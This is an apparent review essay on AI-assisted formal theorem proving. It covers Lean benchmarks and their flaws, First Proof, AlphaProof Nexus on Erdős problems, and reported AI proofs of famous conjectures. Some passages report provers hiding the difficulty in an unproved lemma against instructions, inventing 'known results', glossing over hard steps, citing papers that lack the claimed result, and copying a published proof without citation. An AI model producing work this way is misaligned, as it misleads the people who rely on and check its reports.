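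Ye and colleagues measured the effect of agent software by running three agent systems on the same general model, Claude Opus 4.8, with equal budgets. The systems' average success rates across three competition benchmarks ranged from 45.9% to 57.8%. The best system, their own ProofEvolve, saves the subgoals it proves, even in failed attempts, and reuses them as lemmas on later problems.

The two approaches are also converging. Leanstral is a specialized prover, but Mistral trained it to work as a coding agent. On tasks taken from a real project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, it solved 43.2% within eight attempts, while Claude Opus 4.6 solved 39.6% at seven times the cost. Anthropic has since released much stronger models, so Leanstral's lower cost is a more durable advantage than its higher score.

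### miniF2F and the meaning of a score

For years, most of these comparisons relied on miniF2F, a 2021 benchmark. Its 488 problems come from high-school competitions, including the American AMC and AIME and the IMO, and from MATH, a collection of informal competition problems (*Pythagoras-Prover*, 2026; presentation by Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues). Developers can use half of the problems, the validation set, to adjust their systems, and they report results on the other 244, the test set. The prover receives each problem as a Lean statement and solves it if Lean accepts a complete proof of exactly that statement. There is no partial credit. If the original question was "find x", the Lean statement usually contains the answer, so the prover only has to show that it is right.

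Scores usually take the form pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a problem has an independent chance p of success, the chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 5% and k = 32, this is 1 − 0.95^32, or about 81%, so a prover that usually fails on a single attempt can look strong when it gets 32. Extra attempts don't help with problems it has no chance of solving. If half of a benchmark's problems have a 5% chance per attempt and the rest have none, the score is 2.5% with one attempt and about 40% with 32, and it can never exceed 50%.

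Reporting a score with a large k is honest, because Lean identifies the successful attempt automatically and a user needs only one. But the score means little without the budget, and k describes only part of the budget. In one of Mistral's tests, Leanstral always had eight attempts per PutnamBench problem, but it solved 44 problems with a limit of 50,000 tokens per attempt and 587 with a limit of 4 million. The 32 "attempts" in the experiment by Nabi and colleagues were successive repairs of one proof, so the formula for independent attempts does not apply.

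The following scores, mostly from the figures that Jiang and colleagues and Hubert and colleagues collected, show how miniF2F went from difficult to nearly useless as a test of the best provers:

| First public | System | Test score | Budget per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Proof Artifact Co-training | 29.2% | 8 attempts |
| May 2022 | HyperTree Proof Search | 41.0% | 64 attempts |
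| August 2024 | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | 63.5% | 32 searches of 6,400 generations each |
| February 2025 | BFS-Prover | 72.95% | Combined results of several searches |
| April 2025 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 88.9% | 8,192 attempts |
| July 2025 | Seed-Prover | 99.6% | ByteDance's "medium" setting |
| July 2026 | Leanstral 1.5 | 100% | Not stated |

The budgets vary so much that small score differences between rows are meaningless. But budgets alone can't explain the overall rise, because no budget would have brought the 2021 system close to 100%.

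### What was wrong with miniF2F

The benchmark also changed during those years. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* re-examined it and corrected more than 300 of the 488 Lean statements. Sixteen statements were unprovable, 13 of them in the test set, so no prover could legitimately have scored above 94.7% on the uncorrected version. The near-perfect scores must therefore come from corrected versions, and DeepMind and the developers of Pythagoras-Prover confirm that they used one.

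More often the Lean statement was too easy. Some left out part of the question, added a helpful assumption, or covered only non-negative numbers when the original concerned all real numbers. After the researchers corrected the statements, Goedel-Prover-V2's score on the test set with 32 attempts fell from 82.0% to 74.2%.

They also ran an end-to-end test that resembles a real competition. One model translated the English problem into Lean, and another tried to prove the Lean statement. A proof did not count if it was for a greatly simplified version of the problem. According to the abstract, the best accuracy rose from 40% on the original benchmark to 70% on the corrected one. That overstates the gain, because the paper's results for one fixed pair of models on the test set show a rise from 49.2% to 69.7%.

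The improvement came from making the English and Lean statements match, since the same pair of models was no better at proving theorems. On the original benchmark, Lean accepted proofs for 77.5% of the problems, but for more than a quarter of all the problems, the statement proved was too easy. On the corrected benchmark, Lean accepted proofs for 74.2% of the problems, and 69.7% had an accepted proof of the right statement. The pair scored 61.5% on a harder version, which restored the multiple-choice options and withheld the answers, as the original competitions did.

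### PutnamBench and beyond

Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin built *PutnamBench* from problems in the William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition, which North American undergraduates take each year. Its 672 Lean problems cover analysis, abstract algebra and other university subjects. The competition is so hard that the median score is typically zero out of 120.

In spring 2025, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 5.3% of the PutnamBench problems that DeepMind used for testing. Aleph Prover had solved 637 of the full 672 by 22 December 2025, according to Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2025), and it completed the set on 25 August 2026. Perfect scores were reported for at least four other systems around the same time. PutnamBench, like miniF2F, can now separate the best provers only by how much they spend.

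Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) reports that Aleph's perfect score cost an average of $74 per problem, and nearly $1,500 for the most expensive one. Problems took just over six hours on average, and the average proof required over 2,500 checks by Lean. Aleph also identified 28 problems whose Lean statements did not match the English. Its developers confirmed each correction by hand, and the benchmark's maintainers accepted all of them. So at least 4% of the statements in this benchmark, which people had also written by hand, were wrong.

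Solutions to old competition problems are easy to find online, so a model may have been trained on them. New problems avoid this. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* reports that AxiomProver solved eight of the twelve problems from the December 2025 Putnam in Lean by the end of the contest, and the other four over the following days. That makes it hard to attribute the PutnamBench scores mainly to memory. Keeping problems private also helps, and Vals AI does this with ProofBench, a benchmark of 100 graduate and advanced undergraduate theorems. Epoch AI tracks ProofBench.

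Success at competitions does not guarantee success in more advanced mathematics. Leanstral solved 87 of the 100 graduate-level algebra problems in the FATE-H benchmark but only 34 of the 100 PhD-level problems in FATE-X. *MathAdv* (Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues, 2026) tested provers on university mathematics ranging from topology to Fourier analysis. Goedel-Prover-V2 scored 21.9%, and GPT-5.4 scored 10.6% when it did not run as an agent. The models often found a promising approach but could not turn it into valid Lean. Most also did noticeably worse when experts restated a problem in an equivalent but unfamiliar way, although only 30 problems had such restatements. These results are weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026, which have stronger models and can test their work in Lean as they go.

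The hardest of these tests, lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*, is also the closest to research. It collects difficult theorems, most of which mathematicians have already proved informally, and anyone can submit formal proofs of them. The organisers check submissions with Comparator, the program that Palomar uses. They hoped that publicly available models would fail on most of the problems at launch, and they normally dropped any problem that Aristotle, another AI prover, could solve in a single query. Axiom Math's prover now leads lean-eval with 264 solved problems. These include the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, which Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl proved in 2025, and John Milnor's discovery of a seven-dimensional shape that is topologically a sphere but has a different smooth structure.

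A prover can draw on a published argument for most of these theorems, so a high score is mainly evidence of skill at formalizing difficult mathematics, including any theory the proofs need that Mathlib lacks. The organisers say solutions must be correct but need not be readable or reusable. A system could therefore rank first even if its code has all the faults the sphere-packing team found in Gauss's.

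## Will AI verify mathematics, discover it, or both?

Debates about whether AI can do new mathematics, rather than only formalize known theorems, often mix up three activities. *Checking* means establishing that a given proof is correct. *Finding* means producing a proof or counterexample for a question someone has already posed. *Choosing* means deciding which questions deserve attention and inventing the definitions and theories that make them answerable.

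*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the importance of choosing with the Poincaré conjecture, a question about three-dimensional shapes. Before Grigori Perelman could prove it, William Thurston had to develop a new way of thinking about geometric objects, and Richard Hamilton had to invent a process that gradually changes their shape.

Even a claim that AI can discover mathematics is vague without details. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Tao offers a template for such claims, with blanks for the tool, the expense, the amount of human supervision, the field, the success rate and the quality of the result. People who disagree about the results of 2026 have often filled in these blanks differently.

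### First Proof

On 5 February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and nine other mathematicians posted ten questions from their own research. They had a proof of roughly five pages or less for each question, and none of the proofs had been online before the group released them on 13 February. Many of the questions were lemmas from larger projects, too small to publish alone. At the group's request, ICARM hosted the public discussion of the AI systems' answers.

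The group had first tried many of the questions on GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, with one attempt each and no follow-up. These public models struggled with many of them. The mathematician Daniel Litt told Scientific American that two or three clearly correct answers from public models was about what he had expected.

Companies did much better with systems they had not released. Google DeepMind's Aletheia, an agent that writes informal proofs, answered six of the ten problems correctly, according to *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026). Nobody intervened while it worked, but the team used its own expertise to pick the better answer to each problem from two versions of the agent, one of which got four right and the other five. "Correct" meant publishable after minor revisions. On Problem 8, only five of seven experts thought the proof met that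 standard, and the other two objected to missing detail. When experts later regraded the same six answers for *RMA* (2026) without knowing which system had written them, they judged five correct and one inconclusive. The difference between the two counts is mostly about how much detail a proof needs.

Accounts of OpenAI's result vary more. In March, Avigad mentioned only one OpenAI solution, which experts had called "completely correct and also quite beautiful". OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) lists five answers as probably correct, to Problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10. The company had also believed its answer to Problem 2 until the official commentary and other mathematicians persuaded it otherwise. OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, asked it to expand proofs after experts commented, and chose the best of several attempts. Its five answers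 are therefore not directly comparable with Aletheia's six. Together, the two companies had plausible answers to eight of the ten problems, all except 1 and 3.

The second round, in June, was much stricter. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, themselves ran ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three academic systems that call public models on ten new problems. Thirty specialists refereed the 39 resulting proofs without knowing which system had written each one. Seven problems received at least one passing proof. *ProofCouncil* (2026), which describes one of the academic systems, reports that the system solved six problems at about $350 per problem. Single queries to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cost about $12 each and solved four of the nine problems in the comparison. Public models had struggled with such questions four months earlier.

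The referees found that the systems tended to write out routine steps in detail and gloss over the hardest ones, sometimes citing papers that did not contain the claimed result. Richard Schwartz set a variant of a problem about paper Möbius bands, and three systems solved it by adapting his published proof of the original. Several solutions copied his terminology and labels without citing the paper. One system, however, solved a problem about random partial differential equations with a new method that impressed the referees.

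First Proof tests whether AI can find proofs, and deliberately leaves out whether it can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions. Its organisers say they have no concrete proposal for an experiment that would measure that ability.

### Searching for formal proofs of open problems

First Proof needed 30 specialists to check 39 proofs. In formal proof search, Lean checks the proofs, and people only have to confirm that the statement is the right one. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to questions with no known answer.

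Their system, AlphaProof Nexus, uses a general language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to write and revise Lean proofs. Its most elaborate version also calls AlphaProof on individual subgoals and keeps a shared pool of partial proofs, which another model ranks by how promising they look. The team ran it on 353 open problems from Paul Erdős and his collaborators that already had Lean statements, and it solved nine (2.5%). It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures (9%) from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), after Gemini translated them into Lean.

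One of the nine, Problem 125, had been open since 1996. Take the numbers that use only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9, ...) and those that use only 0 and 1 in base 4 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16, ...), and add one of the first kind to one of the second. Every number up to 61 is such a sum, but 62 is not. The problem was whether these sums always make up at least some fixed positive fraction of the numbers up to N, however large N becomes. The agent proved that they do not. The proof uses the fact that some powers of 3 lie very close to powers of 4. The sums leave gaps just below these powers, and the proof shows that the losses accumulate from one scale to the next.

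People were still needed to pose the right question. The original wording of Problem 125 didn't specify which kind of "density" it meant. After the agent settled one reading, the researchers corrected the statement, and the agent settled the corrected version too. On a problem from a list by Ben Green, the agent proved a version for real-valued functions before Green explained that the complex-valued version was intended. Numerical experiments then suggested a counterexample to the complex-valued version, and the agent proved that the counterexample was valid.

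Each solved Erdős problem cost a few hundred dollars, not counting what the team spent on the 344 failures. The agent often put the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that merely restated the problem, even when instructed not to. It also invented "known results" from the literature. A referee would have to notice such gaps in an informal proof, but in Lean the agent has to mark each one with a `sorry`, and AlphaProof Nexus counts a proof as finished only when no `sorry` is left.

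A much simpler agent, in which Gemini just writes Lean code and reads the error messages, also solved all nine problems when the team tried it afterwards. The elaborate agent was two to five times cheaper on two of the hardest problems but cost roughly twice as much on most of the others. Neither AlphaProof alone nor the simple agent with smaller models solved any. This comparison is biased because it covers only problems that the elaborate agent had already solved. *OEIS Open* (2026) provides better evidence, reporting that simple agents with newer models and a $50 limit per conjecture resolved 22% to 30% of the same 492 statements. The 44 earlier proofs had also passed a manual review for correct translation and novelty, so the counts may not be strictly comparable, but the improvement is large enough that better general models are probably the main reason.

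Jiang and colleagues compiled tables of AI's work on Erdős problems from a community wiki. Formalization, literature search and collaboration with people each have more entries in these tables than AI working alone.

### Three famous problems and how people checked the answers

*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) notes that some open problems can be answered with an object that anyone can check, but the vast majority need a proof of a general statement. Three results from 2026 show how much the type of problem affects the work of verification.

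The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps built from polynomials, such as the one that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). The matrix of this map's partial derivatives has determinant 1 everywhere, and another polynomial map, which sends (u, v) to (u − v², v), undoes it. The conjecture was that a polynomial inverse exists whenever that determinant is a nonzero constant. By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that this is false in three or more dimensions. To check a counterexample, it is enough to multiply out the determinant, confirm that it is a nonzero constant, and plug in two different points that the map sends to the same place. Tao (2026) notes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the example is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it.

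**The unit distance conjecture** needed human referees. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a square give four such pairs, and two equilateral triangles with a common side give five. Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows only very slightly faster than n. No single arrangement can refute a claim about growth, so a disproof has to cover infinitely many arrangements with a general argument. An internal OpenAI model produced one in May, and nine outside mathematicians verified it, as The Decoder (2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*

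**The Riemann hypothesis**, from 1859, concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which control how the prime numbers are distributed. In Lean it takes one line:

```lean
∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 → (¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) → s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

The Riemann Hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. (The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean has to assign one, so the statement excludes that point.) On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. At 17 million lines, it was too long for anyone to referee, but the Lean community certified it the next day after several independent checks. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes this process. A 76,000-line version followed on 25 November,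 and Michael Rubinstein (2026) confirmed both by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

So AI has already discovered mathematics, if discovery means finding proofs and counterexamples that mathematicians had sought for decades. But people posed all three questions and took part in at least some of the searches. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge's recollection that he guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

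A certificate from Lean settles whether the hypothesis is true, but it does not show which idea was decisive, why earlier attempts failed, or which other problems the method might solve. Cutting the proof from 17 million lines to 76,000 left the certificate equally good, but a person can now at least consider studying the proof.

The same problem had come up on a smaller scale in January. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) explains a Lean proof by Aristotle in ordinary prose because the Lean version was hard to follow. The proof was the first recognised case of an AI system solving an Erdős problem on its own with no earlier solution in the literature. In August, according to Willison (2026), OpenAI published solutions to ten long-standing problems, along with Lean code for the results and a generated account of how each proof came together.

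### What would be left for mathematicians?

Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University expects formalization to make AI's mathematics trustworthy. Skuse summarises the forecast in *The Mathematician’s Essay*: AI will formalize huge areas of mathematics, which will let it develop and check ever more complex proofs, until formal work is as fast as writing prose and mathematicians switch to it. The Riemann hypothesis is strong evidence for the first part, because a proof of 17 million lines would have been useless without Lean. But the switch may be unnecessary if AI can write the Lean version, because mathematicians could keep thinking and writing in prose and ask for a certificate when they need one. They would have to learn to read formal statements, which is much less work than learning to write formal proofs.

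Yang-Hui He of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences predicts that mathematicians "will simply become priests to oracles", interpreting machine proofs for everyone else much as philosophers have long interpreted Plato. There is already plenty to interpret, since OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated manuscripts at once on 6 October. An Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence now exists to advise AI companies on releasing results. The weak point in He's prediction is the assumption that people will do the interpreting. ChatGPT wrote much of the explanation of Problem 728, although its human author checked everything. Machines may well become good at exposition too, in which case mathematicians would need another justification for their jobs.

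Akshay Venkatesh, a Fields medallist at the Institute for Advanced Study, doubts that the mathematics itself will stay the same. His *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines* argues that mathematical concepts exist partly because they fit large arguments into small human minds. One example is a problem that AlphaProof solved at the 2024 Olympiad: find all positive integers a and b for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a is the same for every large n. Venkatesh usually works with remainders after division by a prime, because ordinary algebra mostly carries over. AlphaProof worked directly with remainders after division by ab + 1, which is usually not prime.

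For example, if a = 2 and b = 3, then ab + 1 is 7. For n = 5 the two numbers are 35 and 245, both multiples of 7, and the same happens for n = 11, 17 and so on. For n = 6 the first number is 67, which is not a multiple of 7, so the greatest common divisor never becomes constant. The same reasoning eliminates every pair except a = b = 1.

A number theorist can easily translate between the two approaches, but Venkatesh worries about what happens after many such differences accumulate. If machines do the routine work that concepts now make manageable, mathematicians may stop valuing those concepts, and their successors may find today's mathematics almost unintelligible. An older cautionary example comes from symbolic AI, where a program called OTTER proved that a single equation is enough to define a group, one of the basic structures of algebra. The proof is only about thirty lines long, but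 Venkatesh finds even the first few hard to follow and could never use the definition in a course.

David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, argues from experience that theorems get too much of the credit. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), he writes that one of his best theorems was easy to prove once he had the right definitions. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding a framework to express it. One of those definitions later became the key ingredient in his solution of a well-known conjecture, and the solution did far more for his reputation than the definition had. If universities reward theorems and machines can produce them easily, the profession could collapse even though its most valuable work remains undone.

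This account of what mathematicians should value is convincing, but it does not establish that machines can't do the valuable part. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicted in July that within a few years AI would be superhuman at mathematics, including at making conjectures and insightful definitions. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) calls that prediction irresponsible and points out that Niels Abel proved that no general formula using roots solves equations of degree five, but Évariste Galois explained why, with a theory of symmetry that transformed algebra. On this view, AI has so far produced work like Abel's, and nothing in its training obviously leads to work like Galois's.

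The evidence does not yet settle this question. AlphaProof Nexus proved a graph theory conjecture that a program called Graffiti generated in 1996, so machines can already supply both a question and its answer. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve also helped researchers formulate new variants of a classic problem in the same field. These are modest examples, far from a new theory. But results have since gone against people who were confident in 2025 that AI could not find hard proofs, and confidence that it will never find good definitions seems no better founded.

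In an August essay, Avigad objects to the way the whole debate treats "AI for mathematics" as a synonym for getting language models to prove theorems. Avigad writes that this is "sucking the air out of the room" and distracting from SAT solvers and other symbolic search, neural networks that look for patterns in mathematical data, and the patient work of building libraries. Avigad also criticizes mathematics departments for giving job applicants no credit for computer science publications and so pushing out the young people who know these methods best.

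Avigad concedes that the alternatives have had "nowhere near the successes" of neural provers. His explanation is that companies have spent billions of dollars on language models, orders of magnitude more than anyone has spent on the alternatives. That may account for some of the gap, but nobody knows how much. The essay's case for the neglected methods rests more on their promise than on past results.

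The case for libraries is stronger, because provers depend on them. Tsoukalas and colleagues report that their agents succeed mostly in subjects such as combinatorics and number theory, where Mathlib is mature, and still cannot solve problems that require extensive new theory. AI can now write some of the missing library code. Someone still has to decide which definitions to include, and later proofs by people and machines will have to use them.
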